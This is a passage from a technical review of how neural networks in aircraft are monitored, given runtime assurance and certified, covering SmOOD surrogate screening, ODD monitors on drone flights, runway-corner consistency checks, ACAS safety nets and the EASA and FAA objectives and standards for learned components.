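A monitor can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Dario and colleagues call the 40 wrong outputs it rejects the safety gain, the 10 it accepts the residual hazard, and the 95 correct outputs it rejects the availability cost. A stricter threshold reduces the residual hazard but raises the availability cost.

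If a monitor needlessly rejects an input during flight, the aircraft loses a function that the pilot may be relying on. Engineers can use a much stricter monitor in design work, where a needless rejection requires only one extra simulation.

### SmOOD: when to hand a design to the high-fidelity model

Aircraft designers may have to assess thousands of candidate designs. In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) used a surrogate model to assess most of them and sent those with doubtful predictions to a Bombardier high-fidelity model. The surrogate's neural networks used 15 design variables, such as wing shape and engine thrust, to predict maximum take-off weight, time to climb, and the runway length needed to either stop or continue the take-off if an engine fails.

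The high-fidelity model's results normally change smoothly from one design to the next. A surrogate whose prediction jumps when the design barely changes is therefore suspect. The method has five steps:

1. Train the surrogate and measure its errors on validation designs.
2. Label a design as risky if its error exceeds the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the surrogate's average error.
3. Make small random changes to each design. Record the average and variance of the resulting changes in output, and do the same for the surrogate's slopes.
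4. Train a classifier to recognise risky designs from these four numbers.
5. For a new design, use the surrogate's prediction if the classifier's risk score is below 0.5, and otherwise run the high-fidelity model.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a runway length of 1,500 m for each of two designs. Small changes to the first design give predictions of 1,503, 1,498, 1,501 and 1,496 m, which differ from the original by 2.5 m on average. Small changes to the second give 1,540, 1,470, 1,560 and 1,490 m, which differ by 35 m on average. The classifier would probably send the second design to the high-fidelity model.

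The team trained on 2,259 simulated designs and tested on 1,960 others. The high-fidelity model alone took 2 hours 58 minutes.

| Quantity | Risky designs | Risky designs found | Flagged designs that were risky | Reduction in error | Time with SmOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 1.2% | 91% | 72% | 47% | 2 min 38 s |
| Time to climb | 5.3% | 93% | 70% | 45% | 12 min 31 s |
| Runway length | 1.1% | 73% | 76% | 12% | 1 min 54 s |

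The paper reports a 14-fold speed-up for runway length, but the running times imply a 94-fold speed-up. The team also tested Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty estimates did not differ significantly between designs that were predicted well and those that were predicted badly. This result supports the objection of Li and colleagues.

SmOOD is named for out-of-distribution inputs, but the study labels designs by the size of the model's error. The test designs came from the same ranges as the training designs, so the results don't show what happens outside those ranges. Smoothness may be a poor guide there, because networks of this type, which set negative sums to zero, become linear far from their data and so are smooth even where their predictions are wrong.

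SmOOD missed about 7 of roughly 100 risky designs for time to climb. Bombardier's engineers warned that an automated search reports a single best design, so a flaw in that design could stay hidden for a while. The search can also make such a flaw more likely. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) notes that an optimiser may choose designs that look good only because of the surrogate's errors. To prevent this, the paper's method allows a design only if the surrogate is trustworthy in every condition the aircraft's manoeuvres would reach.

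Two other papers use the detailed simulation differently. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), a monitor detects an unfamiliar family of car shapes, and the surrogate then trains on 120 new examples from it. Before this training, the surrogate's squared error on that family was about 19 times that of predicting the average drag for every car. Afterwards, its prediction for the chosen design was within 2.3% of the simulation. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) uses a surrogate only to give the airflow simulation a good starting point. The simulation always computes the final answer, so a poor prediction mainly makes the simulation take longer.

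### Runtime assurance in flight

An aircraft in flight can't wait for a detailed simulation, so engineers usually rely on runtime assurance instead. An unverified component controls the system until the system nears the edge of its safe region, and a decision module then switches to a simpler, verified component. *GURU* (2026) traces this approach to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not do the same job as the component it replaces. A learned autopilot might fly the most efficient route, while its fallback only levels the wings and climbs.

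Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone in place of an air taxi. An onboard network searched the landing site for people, represented by mannequins. Its operational design domain (ODD) covered heights from 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a set area. The network's output counted as trustworthy only if an ODD monitor and a detector of unfamiliar images both accepted the input.

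The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Inside the ODD, these figures were 87% and 96%. The team deliberately broke a limit on half of the flights, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees, so monitoring would make less difference in normal operation. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and an ODD monitor cannot prevent those misses.

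On the last flight, the team put three layers of clear tape over the camera lens. Height, speed and angle were all within limits, and the images' brightness, saturation and entropy looked normal. Only the amount of edges in the images revealed the blur. It was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. A detector that didn't measure edges would have accepted the blurred images.

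The monitors were not connected to the autopilot. The intended fallback was a pilot looking at the camera image, but tape or fog would blur the pilot's view too. The 20 m limit is also a problem because every landing passes through the last 20 m, where someone or something else must look for people.

### Checking the runway against geometry

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check a network's output against the known shape of the runway. The network predicts where the four runway corners appear in the image and how uncertain each coordinate is. A program then finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit the corners best, and adds up the remaining mismatches:

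$$T = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the mismatch in one coordinate after a correction for the fit, and $\sigma_i$ is its predicted uncertainty. A large $T$ means no aircraft position explains the corners. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar test, called RAIM, to reject faulty satellite signals.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude take up six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the uncertainties are right, the chance that the test statistic for a good prediction exceeds a threshold $t$ is therefore $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in 1,000. The system processes at least 30 images a second, so if errors in successive images were independent, there would be a false alarm about every 33 seconds. The network was slightly overconfident, and the team suggests raising its uncertainties by about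 20%. Without that correction, the same threshold would reject about one good image in 120.

The average error in the corner positions was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on 1,261 validation images. When the team artificially shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m, $T$ clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. The paper includes no tests of smaller shifts, which would be harder to detect.

Valentin and colleagues designed the check because a network can report low uncertainty on unfamiliar images even when its predictions are wrong. The check cannot detect errors that move all the corners consistently. If the network shifts the whole runway to the left, a slightly different aircraft position or heading fits the shifted corners almost perfectly. The coordinates can be wrong in eight independent ways, and a wrong position or attitude can account for six of them, so the check misses those.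 Errors in satellite signals are largely separate, but the four corners come from one network processing one image, so they can share an error. Using additional runway markings would let fewer errors go undetected.

### Safety nets and what they cost

A safety net, as Christensen and colleagues use the term, corrects a network's known errors inside its limits. It requires a finite list of possible inputs and a known right answer for each. Engineers run the network on every input and store each one it gets wrong in a table with the right answer. In flight, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. Together, the table and network give the right answer for every listed input, however poor the network is, although a worse network needs a larger table.

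The team built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. One MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Listed inputs | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Network and error table | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Plain table, one byte per input | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

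Both safety nets fit in the 512 MB flight management computer, but a plain table that stores only the advisory for each listed input would give the same advice in less memory (last row, calculated from the input counts of Christensen and colleagues). That is a fairer comparison than theirs, which uses a collision avoidance table of at least 4 GiB. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VerticalCAS net to about 20 MiB, but a plain table can be stored more compactly too.

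Compression matters more at the full scale of ACAS Xu, which has an estimated 1.2 billion inputs per network. If 40 such networks made errors at the HorizontalCAS rate, and each stored error took at least 13 bytes, the error tables would take over 2 GB. That is far less than the 48 GB of a plain table, but still too much for the flight computer.

The guarantee also applies only to the listed inputs. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for each angle, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so it would treat an intruder at 4 degrees as straight ahead. The original tables interpolate between values instead. An earlier safety net from 2021 used proofs that also covered inputs between the listed values, but only for a small part of the input range.

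The anti-icing network could not have this kind of safety net, because its inputs are continuous and engineers know the right answer for only 90 flights.

### Can the fallback carry the safety case?

The attraction of runtime assurance is that engineers could retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions. The network must have no way around the monitor, the monitor must reliably exclude every unsafe action, and engineers must have certified the fallback. Then, whatever the network does,

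$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \sum_t a_t + \eta$$

where $a_t$ is a limit on the chance that the monitor would permit any unsafe action at step $t$, and $\eta$ is a limit on the chance that the certified fallback argument fails.

The formula no longer includes the network, but the monitor now has to be extremely reliable. With one decision per second and a target of one in a billion per hour, $a_t$ can average at most about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, even with a perfect fallback. No practical test could demonstrate that. Engineers might prove it for a monitor that compares altitude with a limit, provided the altimeter is reliable enough, but not for one that classifies images as familiar or unfamiliar. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accordingly calls for more confidence in the monitor than in the learned sensor, and recommends keeping machine learning out of the monitor.

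A monitor that judges most proposed actions correctly may still fail to protect the aircraft if the network can try again after each rejection. If the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% over ten independent unsafe proposals and 92% over fifty.

Wan and colleagues also prove that better software cannot make up for missing measurements. Suppose the anti-icing network ran on board with a monitor that received only the network's eight inputs, none of which describes the cloud. Under the same flight conditions, the monitor would accept the network's predictions as often in a cloud full of large drops as in a thin one. Fixing this would require another sensor.

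In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe the limited performance of simple monitors as a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the network's output, which runtime assurance normally forbids, and prove that this preserves safety under certain conditions. Hardware separation also matters. The DLR monitors ran on the same computer as the network, so one hardware fault could have disabled both. Torens and colleagues left independent hardware out of their study.

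The switch also has to happen early enough. If an air taxi descends at speed $v$, the fallback takes over after a delay $t_d$ and the taxi slows at a rate $a$, it needs a height of

$$h = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 5 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², an automatic switch that takes half a second needs 8.75 m. A pilot who takes three seconds needs 21.25 m, so a warning at the drone's 20 m limit would come too late. Torens and colleagues note that the main industry standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269-21, leaves the choice of thresholds to the user. They also warn about rapid switching back and forth. A designer could prevent this by switching to the fallback above 50 m and returning control to the network only below 45 m.

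Finally, the aircraft needs a safe state to switch to. An air taxi can hover while its battery lasts, and an airliner on approach can usually climb away and try again. Two aircraft on a collision course have no such option, because flying straight on may be the most dangerous choice. Their fallback would have to be another collision avoidance system, verified for the same encounters. If a simpler system can handle all of them safely, the learned system's only advantage is better performance, such as fewer unnecessary alerts.

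## What evidence do certification authorities ask for?

EASA's first rules for learned components are still proposals, and the FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant separately. For now, a manufacturer starts from the standards that cover every other aircraft system and adds evidence where those standards are not enough.

### The standards in use today

Industry committees write these standards, and the authorities accept them as means of compliance. Most have an American and a European edition with the same technical content. For software, these are DO-178C and ED-12C.

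| Standard | Subject | What it can settle for a learned model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | Developing aircraft systems | The component's requirements and its DAL | Whether the training data reflect those requirements |
| ARP4761A | Safety assessment | How severe a wrong output would be | How often the model gives one |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Whether the program computes the network correctly | Whether the network's answers are right |
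| DO-330 | Software tools | How much evidence a code generator or checking tool needs | How well a surrogate matches the physics |
| DO-331 | Models from which engineers produce code | Whether the code matches the model | Why the weights have the values they have |
| DO-333 | Formal methods | When a proof may replace a test | Any requirement nobody has written down |

DO-178C requires more structural coverage at higher software levels. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a warning sounds only when the anti-icing system is on and the aircraft's skin is cold, showing this takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

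The core of a program that runs the anti-icing network needs only one such decision, whether a unit's sum is negative. The program makes this comparison 448 times per prediction, and normally some sums are negative and others positive. A single flight can therefore meet the coverage rules for all three levels.

DO-331 was designed for models that engineers build from written requirements and whose parts they can trace back to those requirements. A trained network is also a model from which engineers generate code, but they cannot trace a layer of 256 units to requirements as they can the parts of a control diagram.

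Under DO-333, a proof can replace some tests if the method is sound, meaning it never reports a requirement as proved when it might be false. Most tools in the 2026 verification competition made at least one error, so an applicant would have to justify its choice of tool.

### Tools, and models that stay on the ground

If a tool replaces or automates required work and nobody checks its output, it needs qualification, which is evidence that the tool works as intended. The strictest of the five tool qualification levels (TQL) is TQL-1.

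| What the tool could do wrong | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers also use its result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

By this logic, the program that trains an airborne network belongs in the first row, because it produces the weights used in flight. Qualifying a large, frequently updated training program to TQL-3 would take a huge amount of work. EASA asks for this qualification only if the applicant claims credit for the training environment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the preferred approach is to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished network.

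The table does not cover a surrogate that engineers use to show compliance with an icing rule, because the surrogate neither produces nor checks airborne software. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out a similar principle for AI-based tools in approved organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

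This principle can be hard to apply. Suppose engineers use the anti-icing network to find the ten conditions with the coldest skin, and then fly those ten. The flights check the network's predictions for those conditions, but not its prediction that the skin is warmer in all the other conditions, which the engineers rely on when they leave those out. They would need a separate analysis of the critical conditions before they could call the outputs fully verified.

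Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA's plan for 2024 to 2027 includes a separate strand on trustworthy AI tools. Until that work produces rules, the most detailed guidance on surrogates is a short section in EASA's concept paper on machine learning.

### Learning assurance and the W

EASA published Issue 02 of that concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. Level 1 AI assists people, and level 2 AI works in a team with them. These levels are separate from the DAL. The paper describes learning assurance as numbered objectives, most with a suggested way to meet them.

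Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to detailed design and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, so the whole process looks like a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned component, define its operational design domain (ODD) and state what quality of data they need (objectives DA-01 to DA-09).
2. They collect, label and prepare the data and divide them into training, validation and test sets (DM-01 to DM-07).
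3. They choose the type of model and set acceptable error levels before training (LM-01 to LM-04).
4. They train the model and compare versions on the validation data (LM-05 to LM-07).
5. They verify the chosen model on the test data and record an exact description of it (LM-08 to LM-15).
6. They turn the description into a program for the aircraft's computer (IMP-01 to IMP-05).
7. They verify that program (IMP-06 to IMP-11).
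8. They check that the verification itself was complete (DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12).
9. They verify the component's requirements in the complete system (DA-10).

The first V covers steps 1 to 5, and the second covers steps 6 to 9. Engineers often go back to earlier steps, but EASA warns that returning to the data or the training after seeing the test results may invalidate the test data, and the applicant would then need a new test set. The guidance does not cover components that keep learning in service, and EASA does not accept them for now.

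An airborne component also needs monitors that check whether its inputs stay inside the operational design domain (ODD) and its outputs stay within the expected performance (EXP-05 and EXP-06). It must record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it did before an accident.

### When are data and verification complete?

DM-07 requires the data sets to be complete and representative. A complete set covers the ODD. EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the points in each, an idea that the DLR coverage method develops. It also suggests principal component analysis, which reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that engineers can see gaps and clusters.

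A representative set has the same distribution as the conditions in service. For a single quantity like altitude, engineers can compare the two distributions with a standard statistical test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

These two aims can conflict. If 1% of flights fly through very cold air, a representative set of 1,000 flights contains about ten of them. A set of the same size with equal numbers of flights in every box might contain 200 cold flights. The second set is much better for finding errors in the cold, but its average error does not estimate the average error in service unless engineers weight the results. An applicant may need a separate test set for each purpose.

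EASA sets no threshold for completeness. Its MLEAP research project concluded that engineers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement.

DM-08, near the end of the process, requires the applicant to "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets", which includes checking that the test data cover the whole ODD to "the necessary level". The applicant must also check that the team identified the input space correctly. A reviewer should notice at this step that the anti-icing network has no input for the water in the cloud. Counting points in boxes would not reveal this, because the boxes only divide up the inputs the network already has.

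For LM-16, the applicant must "confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete". The applicant checks that the test procedures were correct, that every discrepancy has been explained and that the tests cover every requirement. Stability tests, which check that small input changes have small effects, must cover the whole ODD. Performance tests must cover all pairs of ODD parameters.

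Covering every pair of input values is far easier than covering every full combination. If each of the anti-icing network's six continuous inputs is divided into ten bins, and there are two slat positions and three flap positions, there are 6 million full combinations but only 1,806 pairs of values. Each test flight covers 28 of these, one for each pair of inputs. Any two continuous inputs have 100 pairs of values, so if all of these can occur, at least 100 flights are necessary. The 90 measured flights would be slightly too few even if engineers had planned them perfectly and used none for training. EASA does not say how many bins to use, and with five per continuous input the minimum drops to 25 flights.

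Testing every pair of conditions can also miss a fault that needs three at once. If the network goes wrong only when the aircraft is high, the flaps are out and the supply pressure is low, tests could cover all three pairs without combining all three conditions.

### Taking the anti-icing network through the objectives

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the anti-icing network to replace some icing test flights. EASA applies the general learning objectives to surrogates in full and adds two more, SU-01 and SU-02. The table shows the main evidence the manufacturer would have to produce.

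| Objective | Evidence | State of the evidence in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02, DA-03 | A permitted error in degrees, and an ODD with ranges and dependencies for the inputs | Input constraints exist; the permitted error is missing |
| DM-01 to DM-05 | Records of flights, sensors and data preparation | Partly described |
| DM-06 | Separate training, validation and test sets | Ten-fold cross-validation instead |
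| DM-07, DM-08 | Completeness and representativeness of the data | 90 points, mostly with a warm skin |
| LM-04, LM-14 | A limit on how much worse the network may do on new flights, checked on test data | Missing |
| LM-09 | Error on test data | 4.1 and 7.5 °C at the two sensors |
| LM-10 | Tests based on requirements | The sensitivity rules could serve |
| LM-11 | Effect of retraining with changed data or starting weights | Ten networks from ten data splits, a partial answer |
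| LM-12 | Effect of sensor noise | The invariance rule; the network was sensitive |
| LM-13 | Tests in adverse conditions, including deliberately difficult inputs | Counterexample search |
| SU-01, SU-02 | Accuracy of the reference, and the uncertainty the surrogate adds | Sensor tolerances only |
| CM-01 | Stored versions of the data, the network and the tools | Not part of the study |

Ben Braiek and colleagues did not set out to meet these objectives in their research, so the gaps are not a criticism of it. Their search for counterexamples fits the objectives well. EASA suggests adding deliberately difficult inputs to the training data to make a model more robust.

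EASA accepts cross-validation for estimating how much a type of model varies, but also asks for a test set that shares no data points with the training and validation sets. In ten-fold cross-validation, every flight helps to train nine of the ten networks. If the manufacturer then trains a final network on all 90 flights, no flights are left to test it on.

The hardest requirement is LM-04, for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error in development and its error in service. One formula in the concept paper is

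$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $G$ is the gap, $N$ the number of training points, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension $d$ measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. If $d$ equals the number of weights, about 40,000, limiting the gap to 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 29 million training points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often useless for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

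Alternatively, the manufacturer can use the test data alone to bound how often the error would exceed the permitted limit. If nine held-out flights all stay within the limit, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 28% of similar flights would exceed it. Showing that fewer than 1% would exceed it takes about 300 flights without a miss, which would probably cost more than flying the original icing tests.

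For most surrogates, the reference in SU-01 is a detailed simulation, as with the fuel-tank networks from Ghent and Boeing. EASA allows all the data for such a surrogate, including the test set, to come from the simulation, so SU-01 requires a separate statement of the simulation's accuracy. A surrogate that replaces the simulation entirely, which EASA describes as "another step away from reality", must be as credible as the simulation, or the applicant must compensate for the difference.

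### From the trained network to the aircraft's computer

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers with software unsuitable for an aircraft. They then freeze the weights, remove everything used only for training, and convert the result into a program for the aircraft's processor. EASA expects them to list every conversion and validate its effect (IMP-04), to verify that the required properties still hold (IMP-06), and to run the test data through the final program (IMP-08). Existing guidance on software, hardware and multicore processors covers much of this work, but EASA says graphics processors will need new guidance.

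The strictest approach would require the airborne version to reproduce every output to the last bit. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider this very costly and propose an error budget instead. Let $f$ be the true value, $\hat{f}_1$ the output of the trained network and $\hat{f}_2$ the output on the aircraft. Then

$$|\hat{f}_2 - f| \;\le\; |\hat{f}_1 - f| + |\hat{f}_2 - \hat{f}_1|$$

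Valot and colleagues' first example is a network from Airbus Helicopters that estimates an aircraft's weight. On their scale, its average error was 0.053 and the permitted average was 0.07. If the airborne version's estimates never differ from this network's by more than the remaining 0.017, the airborne version must meet the requirement too. They calculated such a margin for eight measures of error and kept the smallest, 0.008, which came from a requirement that the network explain at least 83% of the variation in the data.

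| Version of the weight network | Largest difference in 4,288 samples | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |

The margin of 0.008 is too large because its formula uses the network's average signed error, in which estimates that are too high cancel those that are too low. Going by the published figures, the permitted difference would be only about 0.003 if the implementation error added to the network's own error on every sample. The 16-bit floating-point version would then be borderline. The 32-bit version, which ran on the kind of processor an aircraft might use, would still be thousands of times more accurate than necessary. A second network, which estimates structural loads, gave the same tiny difference on that processor.

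These differences come from samples, so they do not prove a limit for every input. Valot and colleagues point out that the test set EASA prescribes for this step may be neither sufficient nor appropriate, and leave a proof to future work.

The description that connects the two versions also has to be exact. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the mathematics, the number format, the order of the calculations, and the way the processor carries them out. The number format matters because a signed 8-bit integer cannot exceed 127, so the description has to define the result of adding 127 and 1. ONNX, a widely used file format for networks, more or less specifies the mathematics but leaves cases like this undefined. A working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related use.

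An applicant who moves an approved network to a new processor must meet most of the implementation objectives again, but not the training objectives. Using the network for a new function means meeting nearly all of the objectives again. Objectives DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 apply after every change.

### Which texts bind an applicant?

An applicant must comply with the rules in the certification basis. Standards such as DO-178C are optional in principle, but few applicants propose another means of compliance. The concept paper is not binding either, but EASA can apply the paper's objectives to a project through a special condition or a certification review item. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has already done so for several early applicants.

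EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules, in response to the EU's AI Act. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis for this work. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It covers assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. A second proposal is to apply this framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it would come in 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses to comments on the first.

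EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and level 3 systems ("advanced automation"). In some level 3 operations, the person in charge may be remote or absent.

A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing the industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) records that the first SAE ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The target date for the standard was then June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. Reports with worked examples and supporting information are due in June 2027.

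| Text | Status on 5 December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1309 and CS 25.1309 | In force | Yes, as part of the certification basis |
| ARP4754B, DO-178C and related standards | Published | No, but authorities accept them |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with obligations phased in | Yes; aviation requirements come through EASA's rules |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No |
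| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August; still a proposal | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed March 2026; responses pending in September | No |
| Second EASA proposal | Still to come in September | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No |
| FAA AI roadmap | Published 2024 | No |

If ED-324 is published, each authority will still have to recognise it before it becomes an accepted means of compliance, as both did for DO-178C.

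### The FAA's route

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven. The FAA wants to use existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, start with simple functions whose failure would do little harm, and rely on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and will address learned AI first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

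In practice, the FAA settles open questions in an issue paper, which records what it and one applicant have agreed. Collins Aerospace used this process for its cruise adviser. The process began with a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out a means of compliance for this network under several FAA equipment standards. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was a small part of a larger program.

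In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and evidence:

- how closely the output matches the modelling data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD
- the expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in the output
- how much the output changes when an input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

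Most of these overlap with EASA's objectives. The sensitivity rules and counterexample searches are directly relevant to the fifth. The main difference is that all but the last of these describe the finished model, while many of EASA's objectives concern how the applicant made it.

### Which levels have learned components reached?

The cruise adviser, at level D, is the clearest case of an authority agreeing to a means of compliance for a neural network. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

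Christensen and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated learned systems up to level C "for select applications", including a classifier of runway signs. They claim that these systems proved compatible with conventional assurance processes. This is a research result and does not mean that an authority approved the systems at level C.

The pending texts also stop at level C. The first issue of ED-324 will cover only models trained in advance on labelled data, and only up to that level, so an applicant cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. EASA has said that it will initially accept no learned components with level A or B parts, and it limits components trained without labels to level D. A learned collision avoidance system would need a higher level than C, so none of the pending texts would cover it.

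ARP4754B lets designers of ordinary systems lower the assurance level of one component, under strict conditions, by adding an independent component that protects against its errors. EASA does not allow this reduction for a learned component merely because it belongs to a larger system. Each project would have to establish whether EASA accepts a certified monitor as sufficient grounds. If it does, a learned component at level C with a conventional backup at level A might be usable in more critical functions.

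### Adapt the old standards or write new ones?

Both authorities and the industry committee agree that conventional development assurance is not enough for learned models, but they disagree about how much to add to it. The FAA prefers to extend existing methods case by case, while EASA is writing a general framework first. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, describes NPA 2025-07 as a completely new framework that leaves the existing rules for each sector unamended. The second proposal would then connect the framework to those rules.

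ED-324 is a compromise that leaves the software and hardware standards unchanged and adds a layer for machine learning between them and the system standard. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, and repeated delays have borne out this concern. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished model. The committee replies that its approach is based on performance and that the amount of evidence required depends on the safety effect.

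The FAA's objection is serious. Reviewers cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements, so a team could keep perfect records of its flights and still train a network that predicts a colder skin when the supply air gets hotter. An audit of the records would miss this error, but a sensitivity test would find it.

Demonstrating the failure target for level C only by testing the finished model would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. Few applicants could do that for each version of a network, so some of the confidence has to come from proofs or from how the team chose its data.

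How far the old standards apply depends mostly on whether engineers have an independent source of correct answers. The collision avoidance tables are one such source, and Christensen and colleagues describe work that treats an exhaustive comparison with them as ordinary requirements-based verification. Engineers have no similar source for a network that reads camera images or predicts the skin temperature of a wing, so the new objectives on data have to serve much of the purpose that a written specification serves elsewhere.

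In the meantime, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that the cost could keep learned functions off aircraft altogether. They want both authorities to adopt ED-324 once it is finished and to accept each other's findings until then.
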